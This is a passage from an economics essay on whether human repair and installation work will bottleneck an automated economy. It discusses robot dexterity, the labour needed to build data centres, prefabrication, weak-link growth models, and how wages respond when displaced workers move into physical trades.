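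Old machines also differ from their drawings. Friedrich and colleagues leave open what a robot should do when wear or corrosion stops a part from coming off. A technician might try penetrating oil, heat or a saw. The technician also has to judge how much force the rest of the machine can withstand.

Flexible cables are difficult for robots to handle because they bend differently every time something touches them and hide whatever is behind them. Hong and colleagues list recognising and tracking cables among the tasks that advanced robots still fail at. Cables may also be getting harder to maintain, since faster links need more fibres in each cable and therefore more delicate cleaning. Cableless racks would remove these problems inside the rack, but someone would still have to connect one rack to another.

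Robots have trouble working by touch in confined spaces. A mechanic can find a bolt behind a pipe by feel, while most robots depend on cameras, which don't help when the bolt is hidden. People also struggle in some tight spaces. Hong and colleagues observed that technicians have difficulty getting a finger between densely packed cables, and sometimes pull on the cable instead because it is easier. They also have trouble removing heavy equipment at head height or above. A thin gripper on a rail could do better at both jobs.

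Experienced technicians also know things that nobody has written down. AI systems can learn some of this knowledge from records of past repairs. HardwareDx learns partly from what technicians did and whether the machine then passed its tests, and it can apply what it learned on one type of machine to the next. When Google's H200 servers became generally available, HardwareDx diagnosed 72 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the rules. Four months later it reached 94 per cent.

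Repair records contain much less information about manual skill than about diagnosis. They list the part and the action, but not how hard the technician pushed or how the connector felt when it clicked into place. Some entries are wrong, and when a technician reseats several parts at once, nobody can be sure which one fixed the problem. Robots could eventually collect the missing data by logging the force of every movement and sharing it across a fleet. Until then, AI will probably learn what to repair faster than how to repair it.

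### Whether robots need hands like ours

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that today's humanoids will not become dexterous even if investors spend billions of dollars on training them. His main reason is that the usual training methods, which rely on showing robots how people move, capture almost none of what the roughly 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of a human hand detect. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

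One reply is that most repair work does not need hands as good as ours. People who wear a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. People with numb fingertips are clumsy, but they can still pick things up by watching what they do. Engineers can attach a screwdriver to a robot's wrist so that the robot does not have to hold it. Designers can often change a job that needs fingers so that it no longer does.

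The prosthesis example shows that crude hardware is enough when a human brain controls it. AI may not be able to control a crude gripper as cleverly, given Brooks's point about missing touch data. But if AI systems become good at understanding physical situations in general, they may be able to plan around a poor sense of touch, as the people in these examples do.

Brooks expects plenty of robots in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. Hong and colleagues also reject humanoids and hand-like grippers for most data centre work, but they believe the technology for robot repair is nearly within reach. Brooks could therefore be right about humanoids even if specialised machines take over much of the work in data centres.

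His argument matters more for old factories, ships and basements, where every repair is a little different and few owners will pay for a redesign or a special gripper. Automating that work would take general-purpose robots with close to human skill. Progress on cabling would be a useful early sign, since cabling combines flexible materials, tight spaces and poor visibility. If a robot could wire a GB300 rack unsupervised, the case for a long human role in repair would be much weaker. If data centres removed the cables instead, they would need fewer technicians, but forecasters would learn little about when robots could repair everything else.

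## How much labour it takes to install new automation

A company that keeps the same equipment for years seldom notices the work of installing it, but one that doubles its stock of machines every year needs far more labour for installation than for maintenance.

### The steps of an installation

Most installations go through the same steps, whether the new equipment is one robot or a building full of servers:

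| Step | What happens | Who usually does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Measure the site, check the floor and the power supply, design the layout | The owner's or integrator's engineers |
| Site works | Prepare the ground, pour foundations or strengthen a floor | Construction crews |
| Power and pipework | Run cables, cooling pipes and compressed air | Electricians and pipefitters |
| Placing | Lift the machines into position and anchor them | Crane and rigging crews |
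| Programming | Teach each machine its task and connect it to the plant's software | The integrator's or maker's engineers |
| Safety checks | Test guards, emergency stops and electrical protection | Safety engineers and inspectors |
| Commissioning | Run everything together and adjust it until it works | Commissioning engineers, with the trades on call |
| Handover | Train the staff and pass on drawings and spare parts | The integrator and the owner's technicians |

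A robot cell in an existing factory may need almost no site works, so most of the effort goes into programming and adjustment, whereas most of the effort in a data centre goes into construction and wiring.

### Thirty-six hours or four months

AGIBOT announced that integrating its G2 robots into the production line at Longcheer's tablet factory had taken less than 36 hours. In the same release, Longcheer's Li Long said that getting the robots into mass production took four months, about eighty times as long.

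AGIBOT does not define line integration, but it probably means placing the robots on the line and connecting them to it. If so, the four months would include the programming and much of the work on the roughly 60 problems that Zhang heard about at the factory. They may still leave out some preparation. By early November 2025, AGIBOT and Longcheer were already running a pilot in which robots learned by trial and error on an active line, according to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025).

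Set-up time matters because set-up accounts for most of the cost of installing a conventional robot, as the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out. If an arm costs $50,000 and its set-up costs $150,000, halving the price of the arm saves the buyer an eighth of the total, while halving the set-up cost saves three eighths.

AI-based control can reduce this labour. AGIBOT says its robots need no custom tooling and can handle a mix of models on the same line. Copying what one robot has learned to the others may save more. If five engineers worked full time for the four months, they would have spent about 2,900 hours. That is about 360 hours per robot for eight robots, but only 29 for the 100 robots that AGIBOT planned to deploy by the third quarter of 2026, provided they all do the same job. A factory that wants each robot to do something different would save much less.

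Better control does little to shorten the safety checks. At a Schaeffler bearing factory in South Carolina, a humanoid robot called Digit carries baskets of parts inside a Plexiglas cage. IIoT World (2026) reports that no global standard covers humanoids working alongside people, so each site has to negotiate its own safety perimeter. Schaeffler expects that by the end of 2026, a version that can detect people will work without the cage.

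A warehouse would make a useful middle case because it combines a large building with many identical robots. But Amazon has not published how long each step took at its Shreveport warehouse or how many people it needed.

### A 50-megawatt data hall

Data centres are better documented. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates how long it takes to build a liquid-cooled 50-megawatt AI hall in the United States. All three authors work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the chip and data centre industries.

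| Phase | Months |
| --- | --- |
| Permits | 12 to 13 |
| Groundworks | 4 to 6 |
| Structure and shell | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| Mechanical and electrical fit-out | 7 to 11 |
| Commissioning | 3 to 8 |

Construction usually takes 18 to 24 months and can't start until the permits are granted, so the whole project takes two and a half to three years.

The fit-out takes about 12,000 hours of on-site work per megawatt. A 50-megawatt hall therefore needs 600,000 hours, or about 340 people working full time for a year. About 300 workers are on site at the peak.

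Commissioning starts in the factory, where the maker tests each unit individually. On site, engineers check that the equipment arrived undamaged, switch on each system separately and test how it performs. Finally, they run everything together and simulate failures, such as losing the grid supply. Much of the delay comes from connecting the equipment to the building's control software. Someone has to wire, name and check every point that reports data, and each of several hundred power units may have dozens or hundreds of these points. Bontigui and colleagues warn that some builders promise a data centre in six to nine months partly by cutting commissioning short, so faults appear once the centre is running.

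Estimates of the labour vary widely. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes about five person-years per megawatt, including 1,800 hours of electricians' work. Bontigui and colleagues put electricians' share of construction hours at 30 to 40 per cent, which implies at least 3,600 hours per megawatt, twice the CSIS figure. Chmura, a labour-market consultancy, cites a study that found a peak of only 0.7 to 2 construction workers per megawatt, compared with six in the 50-megawatt example. A forecast of how many electricians the boom needs could therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if its growth assumptions are right.

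### Why growth matters more than the number of machines

Maintenance grows with the number of machines in use. Installation grows with the number that owners add or replace each year. For each machine in place at the start of the year:

Human hours per year = maintenance hours + installation hours × (growth rate + scrappage rate)

Suppose a machine takes 100 hours to install and 20 hours a year to maintain, and owners replace 10 per cent of their machines each year. If the number of machines also grows by 3 per cent a year, owners install 13 machines a year for every 100 they have. Installation then takes 13 hours a year per existing machine, and maintenance brings the total to 33 hours.

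| Yearly growth | Maintenance hours | Installation hours | Total | Installation's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 3% | 20 | 13 | 33 | 39% |
| 25% | 20 | 35 | 55 | 64% |
| 100% | 20 | 110 | 130 | 85% |

Machines that arrive during the year need some maintenance too. If they arrived evenly through the year, the total in the last row would be about 140 hours, and installation would still take nearly four fifths of it.

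If an economy went from 3 per cent growth to doubling every year, it would need four times as many workers in the first year, when it had hardly any more machines than before. That number would then double every year unless installation became quicker. If growth stopped, the labour per machine would fall from 130 hours to 30, and more than three quarters of the workers would have nothing to do. Having many installers during a boom is therefore poor evidence that the economy will need them for long.

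How much labour better technology saves also depends on how fast the number of machines grows. If the number doubled every year, robots that halved the maintenance hours would reduce total hours by only 8 per cent, while robots that halved the installation hours would reduce them by 42 per cent. Short-lived machines also add installation work, as fast growth does. If owners replaced half their machines every year, as they might if better designs came out as fast as Amazon's engineers now develop them, they would need 73 hours of labour per machine even at 3 per cent growth.

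Installation takes more labour than maintenance when the yearly rates of growth and scrappage add up to more than the yearly maintenance hours divided by the installation hours, which is 20 per cent in this example. The threshold may be lower for data centres. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that large projects often promise between a few dozen and a few hundred permanent jobs. If the 50-megawatt hall had 50 permanent staff, they would work 87,500 hours a year, so the fit-out alone would take as much labour as seven years of running the hall. The threshold would then be about 15 per cent a year, and probably lower, because permanent staff also include guards and managers, who don't do maintenance.

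### The data centre boom as a test

The data centre boom is the closest current test of what happens when installation work grows quickly. Five American companies planned to spend a combined $700 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025, much of it on chips and data centres (Fortune, 2026). Building data centres requires electricians, who take four to five years to train. CSIS estimates that by 2030 the boom will require between 63,000 and 140,000 more skilled workers than normal growth would supply.

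On Skillit, a hiring platform for construction, the average salary is $81,800 on data centres, 32 per cent more than the $62,000 on other projects (Fortune, 2025). Bontigui and colleagues report that the developer Crusoe raised wages by 30 per cent to attract people to its site in Abilene, Texas, which needed over 9,000 workers at its peak.

The effect on pay across the whole industry is smaller. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Data Centers* reports that average hourly earnings in construction rose 5.0 per cent in the year to March 2026, compared with 3.4 per cent in the private sector as a whole. Brookings found no effect on wages in the areas around new data centres, but its data end in 2024 and would miss most of the recent rise.

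There is less evidence that shortages delay projects. The contractors' association surveys construction firms every summer, and a falling share of them blame delays on a lack of workers:

| Year | Firms reporting delays from worker shortages |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 66% |
| 2023 | 61% |
| 2024 | 54% |
| 2025 | 45% |
| 2026 | 42% |

The figures up to 2025 come from the Associated General Contractors of America's *2025 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2025), and the latest from its *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026). Worker shortages were still the most common cause of delay in 2026, ahead of shortages of electrical equipment (29 per cent) and missing approvals or inspectors (26 per cent). The decline is more striking because the association lobbies for training money and work visas, and so has a reason to stress shortages.

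The survey covers all kinds of construction, though, and weak demand for other projects seems to have freed workers for data centres. In 2026, 37 per cent of firms had cut headcount by at least 5 per cent over the past year, and 55 per cent had recently had a project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or scaled back. Labour is scarcer for data centres, whose builders name the availability of workers or subcontractors as their biggest challenge. Among all firms with openings for electricians, 81 per cent have trouble filling them.

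Data centres can still recruit workers from the much larger construction industry. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) forecasts that they will make up 4.5 per cent of American construction by 2030. Four more doublings would take them to 72 per cent if total construction stayed the same size, and higher pay could then no longer solve the labour shortage by attracting people from other building sites. Local markets are affected sooner. Oxford Economics' *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets* finds that construction costs in the main data centre regions are rising about twice as fast as the national average.

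### What sets the opening date

Most reports of late data centres blame causes other than labour. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a warning from the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be delayed, and cited power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition. Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) reported that in September Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 per cent of planned capacity to open within two years.

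Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reply that many of the late projects were never realistic. Some developers announced sites without a customer, equipment orders or a grid connection. SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build by the end of 2026 by only about 1 per cent over six months. It sells that forecast, but it checks sites using satellite images, which are better evidence than press releases.

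Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a delay at a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius. The developer promised the first 50 megawatts in four months, and late deliveries pushed that to six. The shell went up quickly, but installing and commissioning the equipment inside took much longer. The 50 megawatts were probably complete only after ten or eleven months, which is still quick for the industry. A shortage of skilled workers may have contributed to the delay, but there is no public evidence that it did.

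A data centre opens when the building, the power supply and the chips are all ready. Extra electricians bring the opening forward only if the building would be the last of these to be ready. When it is, owners will pay a great deal for them. Bontigui and colleagues put the cost of an electrician at $63 an hour with overtime and site premiums, so the 12,000 hours of fit-out per megawatt cost about $760,000. A 30 per cent pay rise adds about $230,000. Each month that finished chips sit idle costs their owner about $500,000 per megawatt in depreciation, so the rise is worth paying if it brings the opening forward by two weeks.

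The data centre operator QTS puts the effect of labour pressure much higher, at 20 to 30 per cent of construction cost per megawatt. Its estimate presumably includes lower productivity and contractors' margins as well as wages. On either figure, electricians are economically necessary by a wide margin. So far builders have mostly responded to the shortage by paying more, but that may not last, as Bontigui and colleagues expect a national shortage of electricians in 2027 if each gigawatt keeps taking as much labour as it does now.

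### Moving the work into factories

Builders are trying to reduce that labour through prefabrication, which means making parts of the building in a factory and delivering them ready to install. Electrical rooms arrive with the wiring done, and cooling equipment comes on frames with its pipes attached.

| 50-megawatt AI hall | Built on site | Mostly prefabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permits | 12 to 13 months | 12 to 13 months |
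| Construction | 18 to 24 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Fit-out hours on site, per megawatt | 12,000 | 4,500 |
| Cost per megawatt, without chips | $14.6 million | $13.5 million |

Bontigui and colleagues, who made these estimates, also expect licensed electricians' hours to fall by 85 per cent, which matters because these workers are hard to replace quickly. The cost falls much less than the site hours because much of the work moves to a factory, which adds its own profit margin.

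If site work took 4,500 hours per megawatt, the same crews could fit out 2.7 times as much capacity. Builders who wanted to double their output every year could then do so for about 17 months without needing more site workers, after which the number needed would again double every year. Prefabrication would only postpone the shortage unless it kept improving.

The more lasting effect of prefabrication may be on the kind of work that remains. An electrician on a building site has to work around whatever the other trades have left in the way. In a factory, workers make the same connection at the same bench hundreds of times, so the owner can justify the cost of automating it. Installation becomes routine factory work, which companies usually automate first.

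In Project Houdini, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has factories build sections of data hall about 45 feet long, with the services for the racks already fitted. This work used to take up to 15 weeks on site and now takes two or three. Compass, which builds data centres for other companies, makes 70 to 85 per cent of each building off site and puts up the frame and roof in about three weeks.

Even with prefabrication, crews have to do the groundworks on site, as well as the final commissioning, because the grid supply, generators and batteries are first connected there. Loads more than about 16 feet wide can need a bridge review that takes one to three weeks in each state they cross. The factories also have backlogs, and Vertiv, a large supplier, takes over a year to deliver. Some operators and contractors complain that the units are unreliable, and on-site repairs can use up the time that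 prefabrication saved.

### Robots on the building site

Robots have begun to do some of the work on building sites. The tool maker DEWALT and August Robotics have built a group of robots that drills the thousands of holes a data centre's concrete floor needs for anchoring racks, pipes and cable supports. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) reports the companies' results from a pilot with a large cloud company. The robots drilled more than 90,000 holes up to ten times as fast as conventional methods, and 99.97 per cent were correct.

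The companies also say the robots saved about 80 weeks across ten projects, or eight weeks each. For a building that takes 18 to 24 months, that is 8 to 10 per cent of the schedule. This is a big gain from automating one task, but drilling suits robots unusually well because the floor is flat, the holes are much alike, and their positions are already in a digital plan.

Cabling has none of these advantages. Data Center Frontier lists it among the jobs that remain difficult, partly because a small mistake can cause an outage. In its roadmap, robots do basic hands-on tasks in data halls two to four years after January 2026, and buildings designed around robots come later.

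AI is already useful in the design stage. Bontigui and colleagues describe software from Aran Industries that cuts the electrical design of a facility from more than two months of work by several engineers to a few hours of computing and one engineer's review. In the 2026 survey, 67 per cent of contractors expected AI to have its greatest impact in their own firms on estimating and bidding, and 66 per cent on reviewing documents and contracts.

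### Designing the site for the machines

In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI can help engineers design machines, products and their surroundings together, so that simple equipment can do the assembly. Robots would then not need to learn to install today's equipment in today's buildings. His examples include solar panels designed for a machine to place and wind turbines designed for smart cranes to assemble.

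Some companies are moving toward sites that are easier for robots to work in. Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, is considering humanoid robots for a new factory in Houston, which IIoT World describes as better suited to them than existing plants because it has more space. Nvidia publishes standard designs for whole AI data centres, and a builder who repeats a design can also reuse the instructions for the robots.

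Drexler considers the one-off assembly of specialised machinery hard to automate but unimportant, because it happens rarely. This is reasonable when growth is slow, because a production line that runs for ten years needs assembling only once. It's less convincing when the number of lines doubles every year, because assembling new lines could take most of the labour. Drexler's argument would still hold if factories mass-produced the machinery, because its assembly would no longer be one-off.

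A standard design also can't remove differences between sites, such as the soil, the grid connection and the local rules. A unit narrow enough to travel through Virginia without a special review can still need one in Ohio. Permits are a particular problem because robots can't speed them up much. A common design helps a little. The developer EdgeConneX estimates that it can complete 30 to 60 per cent of the permit documents before the builder adapts them to a site. But problems with air permits and a gas pipeline, which more installers would not have solved, delayed an Oracle project in New Mexico to 2029, by Knuhtsen and colleagues' estimate.

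The difficulty of installing machines in old buildings matters less if growth is fast. When the number of machines doubles every year, more than half of them are less than a year old, and owners could put most of those in buildings designed for robots. With 3 per cent growth, only about one machine in eight is that new, and many would go into existing plants. But a boom can also push companies to reuse old buildings because they are in a hurry. Nebius is putting a data centre in a former Bridgestone tyre factory in Béthune, in northern France, which avoids some of the construction and permits that a new site would need.

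## When leftover human work limits the whole economy

Maintenance and installation are a small part of the work in most economies, but every machine needs both. If machines did everything else, the amount of this work people could do might limit total output.

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work and machines take over 94 of them. If nothing can stand in for the other six hours, the 100 hours that used to make one product now make about 17. In general, when machines cannot do a share *s* of the original labour, output per worker can rise to at most 1/*s* times its old level, however many machines there are:

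| Share of the original labour left to people | Highest possible output per worker, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| 33% | 3 times |
| 6% | 17 times |
| 3% | 33 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

An economy can reach these limits only if everyone whose job disappears moves into the leftover work. Suppose six workers in every hundred repair and install machines, and the other 94 lose their jobs and do no other work. The six can support only as much output as before, so output does not rise. Output can reach the limit of 17 times its old level only if the number of technicians also grows 17-fold.

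### How large the leftover share is

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has estimated the share for heavy industry in a series of essays on an AI industrial explosion. He discusses the essays in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. He assumes an economy that spends its output on building more machines and has artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially any job a person can do remotely.

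Binder started from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and replaced the human labour in them with chips and robots. Most consumer goods and services dropped out, leaving mainly construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry. He then used O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to break the jobs in these industries into activities, and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them:

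| Kind of task | Share of the work |
| --- | --- |
| Unnecessary without human workers, or possible to do remotely | More than half |
| Operating vehicles and machines, reading instruments, judging by eye | 14% |
| Work that needs movement and dexterity | 33% |

Half of the hands-on work is in factories, and 32 per cent is outdoors. People who maintain and repair equipment, and often install it, do the remaining 18 per cent. Hands-on work is 33 per cent of all labour in these industries, so these jobs make up about 6 per cent of the total.

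The 6 per cent figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Binder weighted each activity by the number of people who do it, so an activity that takes ten minutes a week may count as much as one that takes all day. The split by occupation also misplaces some work. Factory workers do some repairs themselves, while robots could take over a lot of the maintenance crews' regular servicing.

The 6 per cent comes from today's slow-growing industries, and installation would take a much larger share of the labour if the number of machines doubled every year. But the 6 per cent is work that is hard to automate, and robots could probably do some of it. Binder guesses that today's machines, if controlled by a capable AI, would fail at only a few per cent of tasks, mainly routing cables and working by feel in hidden places. A forecaster might reasonably use anything from 2 to 15 per cent, which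 puts the limit between 50 times and 7 times today's output per worker.

How soon an economy reaches such a limit depends on how fast it grows. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. At that pace, an economy with a 6 per cent leftover share would reach its limit in about four years. At 3 per cent growth a year, it would take about 95 years.

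### When other things can stand in for human work

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. A factory that is short of technicians can run its machines longer between services, or scrap parts it would once have repaired. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions. At 1, each input's share of total spending stays constant when its price changes. Above 1, firms switch so readily that output can keep growing even if one input stays fixed.

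Below 1, there is still a limit, but it is higher than 1/*s*. If all the displaced workers move into the leftover work:

Highest possible output per worker, as a multiple of its old level = (1/*s*)^(1/(1 − σ))

If none of them move, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ) instead. For a leftover share of 6 per cent, the limits are:

| Elasticity | Everyone moves into the leftover work | Nobody moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
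| 0 | 17 times | No rise |
| 0.3 | 56 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 278 times | 17 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Both formulas follow from the model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links". The model uses an elasticity of 0.3, mainly because a review of many earlier studies found that average for capital and labour. Some recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since the dot-com boom, although computing power has grown enormously. This is consistent with an elasticity below 1, which implies that the price of an increasingly plentiful input falls faster than its quantity grows.

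This evidence describes whole economies and shows little about technicians in particular. For them, the elasticity is probably close to zero on the day a machine breaks and much higher over ten years, which gives designers time to build machines that need less repair.

### When pay rises and when human work becomes optional

The elasticity also affects what share of the gains goes to the people who do the leftover work. In the next table, machines do 94 per cent of the tasks and produce ten times as much as people used to. The same number of people as before do the other 6 per cent, and no machine can replace them.

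| Elasticity | Total output | Pay for leftover work | Its share of all income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3.2 times | 50 times | 93% |
| 0.5 | 6.5 times | 42 times | 39% |
| 1 | 8.7 times | 8.7 times | 6% |
| 2 | 9.2 times | 3 times | 2% |

Pay rises in every row, even when the elasticity is above 1 and the workers' share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a different model. As AI expands, labour's share of income falls once the elasticity between AI and labour passes 1, but wages fall only once it passes about 3.

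If the people doing the leftover work all stopped, output would fall by about 4 per cent in the last row and collapse in the other three. Human work can become optional because customers and firms can make do with other things, as in the last row, or because a machine learns the job. In the second case, the elasticity between tasks no longer protects the worker, because the machine supplies the same task.

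### From Baumol to weak links

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how work whose productivity grows slowly can hold back an economy, an effect now known as the cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' wages have still had to rise, because musicians could otherwise leave for industries where productivity has grown. Live music has therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Similarly, if factories kept getting more productive and technicians did not, repair would take up a growing share of total spending, and economic growth would slow towards the growth in technicians' productivity.

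Baumol's argument concerns the quantity of work, while Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, concerns its quality. If a product needs 20 steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of the products come out right. If one of those steps succeeds only half the time, the figure drops to 41 per cent. A worker who prevents such a failure is worth more when the other steps go well, because the failure would more often ruin an otherwise good product.

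Automation can therefore make the remaining human work more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can concentrate on the others and do them better, so the worker's income can rise. A technician who no longer spends the morning on diagnosis could take more care over the repair. But the gain is small when extra attention barely improves the remaining task, as with a five-minute cable swap.

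### Whether the last bottleneck disappears

Recent models of AGI differ mainly in whether machines eventually take over every bottleneck. In Restrepo's model they do. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, so an extra hour of it would eventually be worth more than any finite cost of automating it. Only supplementary work (called accessory work in Restrepo's first draft) can be left to people, because growth does not depend on it.

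Workers who can do a bottleneck task that machines cannot do earn a scarcity premium. Restrepo shows that the premium disappears when machines learn the last task that those workers can do. Their wages drop suddenly if know-how is holding automation back, but adjust gradually if computing power is the constraint. Technicians' wages would drop suddenly if a software update enabled a large existing fleet of robots to do repairs. They would adjust gradually if robots could already do repairs but factories had not yet built enough of them.

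Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops the assumption that every task can be automated at a finite cost. Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find easy, such as gripping and walking, are often the hardest for machines. Bara shows that if machines can never do some essential physical task, labour can keep a constant share of income forever, even with unlimited computing power. The proof uses an elasticity of 1, and the result follows almost directly from assuming that machines can never do the task.

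Bara also gives an example in which machines take over physical work after about 92 years. It is not a useful forecast, because Bara treats the world's AI computing capacity of about 10²² operations per second as a yearly total. Correcting that would shorten the 92 years to about six. The example also assumes only half a million full-time workers, and a thousand times as many would add about 35 years.

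Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, expect a slow transition because it may stay cheaper to employ people for many tasks that machines can already do. They cite a computer vision study estimating that people would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year. They also note that scarce materials could limit growth after AGI. Korinek and Suh (2024) explored that possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* and found that it could lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages, because labour would no longer be the scarce input.

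*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that the scarce human input will be checking what AI systems have done. Some installation work is of this kind, since safety inspectors and commissioning engineers mostly check other people's work. But the argument holds only if AI systems can't reliably check each other.

Jones and Tonetti simulate one economy in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people and another in which machines eventually do everything. In the first, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. In the second, growth explodes. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in American business since 1950, the two paths look the same for 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its old trend. In that case, we could not tell from growth figures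 over the next few decades whether people will always be needed.

These results depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but when they halved ChatGPT's automation rate, that estimate dropped to 0.1 points.

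In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and, if no task resists automation forever, incomes explode around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the simulation, arguing that automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

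Both sides could accept the weak-link arithmetic. If machines learn to do repairs within ten years, a low elasticity matters only until then. Evidence on robots' dexterity and reliability therefore matters to this dispute at least as much as estimates of the elasticity do.

### How quickly more workers could arrive

The table in which technicians' pay rose 42-fold assumed that nobody else could do their job, but pay that high would lead others to try. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models this response, in which people who do cognitive work may look for manual jobs when AI pushes down their wages.

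Many workers displaced by AI could move into repair and installation. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, note that 60 per cent of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that AI could eventually do most of what they do. If repair and installation employ about 6 per cent of workers, as Binder's count suggests for heavy industry, about ten times as many people might switch to these jobs as already do them.

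Here is how their arrival would affect pay, with an elasticity of 0.5 and machines again producing ten times as much as before:

| People doing the leftover work | Total output | Pay per person | Total pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as before | 6.5 times | 42 times | 42 times |
| Twice as many | 8.1 times | 16 times | 33 times |
| Five times as many | 9.4 times | 3.6 times | 18 times |
| Ten times as many | 10 times | Same as before | 10 times |

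Doubling the number of technicians cuts their pay by more than half. By the last row, the economy employs ten times as many technicians as before, but they earn no more than they did at the start. So technicians can be in strong demand and still earn ordinary pay.

In practice, newcomers would enter the trades slowly. Electricians need years of training, many jobs require a licence, and some former desk workers can't climb ladders or move to where the work is. The pay premium on data centre sites shows that shortages can last for years when demand grows faster than workers can be trained. Having AI direct workers on the job could shorten that training.

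### What AI direction could add

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought roughly estimated in 2025 that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The gain would come from more people doing physical work after AI takes over their old jobs, and from AI guidance bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best.

If twice as many people did physical work, each would still have to produce five times as much as workers do today for physical output to rise tenfold. Measured productivity gains are much smaller. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 per cent on average, and by more among the less experienced. The 30 per cent cut in maintenance time at Schneider Electric's Shanghai factory would let technicians do about 43 per cent more maintenance per hour.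 With twice as many workers, gains of this size would raise physical output to between 2.3 and 2.9 times today's level.

These are early tools, and an AI system that watched every movement through a camera could do much better. Even so, the tenfold estimate has three weaknesses:

- The two gains overlap. Someone who has never held a torque wrench needs AI guidance just to reach an ordinary technician's level, so the same guidance can't also make that person as good as the best.
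- Guidance saves thinking time more than hands-on time. If diagnosis and planning take half of a technician's day, eliminating them doubles output at most. The technician still has to walk to the machine, lift the cover off and wait for parts.
- The gap between average and excellent workers is uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar assume that ability follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, copying their methods could add more than the estimate allows. But some of the best workers' lead may come from strength, tools or easier jobs, which AI cannot pass on.

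Even the full tenfold gain would not remove the bottleneck for long in a very fast-growing economy. If the number of machines doubled every year, demand for human work would rise tenfold in three years and four months, unless engineers also reduced the labour each machine needs.

AI direction can make technicians more productive but leave them earning less than they would without it. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose no newcomers arrive but AI helps each existing technician do five times as much work. Pay per person is then about 18 times its original level, compared with 42 times without the AI. Because firms can't easily replace the work with other inputs, its price falls by a larger factor than its quantity rises.

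### Demand, pay and bargaining power

In Kording and Marinescu's model, which combines several of these effects, AI takes over tasks that need no physical presence, and displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. In their main simulation, wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive, then fall as the crowding gets worse. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages instead keep rising until some time after AI has taken over all the non-physical work, then level off. More buildings, vehicles and machines also support wages, because they give the people who move into physical jobs more to work with.

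All of this assumes that physical work stays hard to automate, but past experience with robots is less encouraging. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites an estimate that each additional robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by 0.42 per cent.

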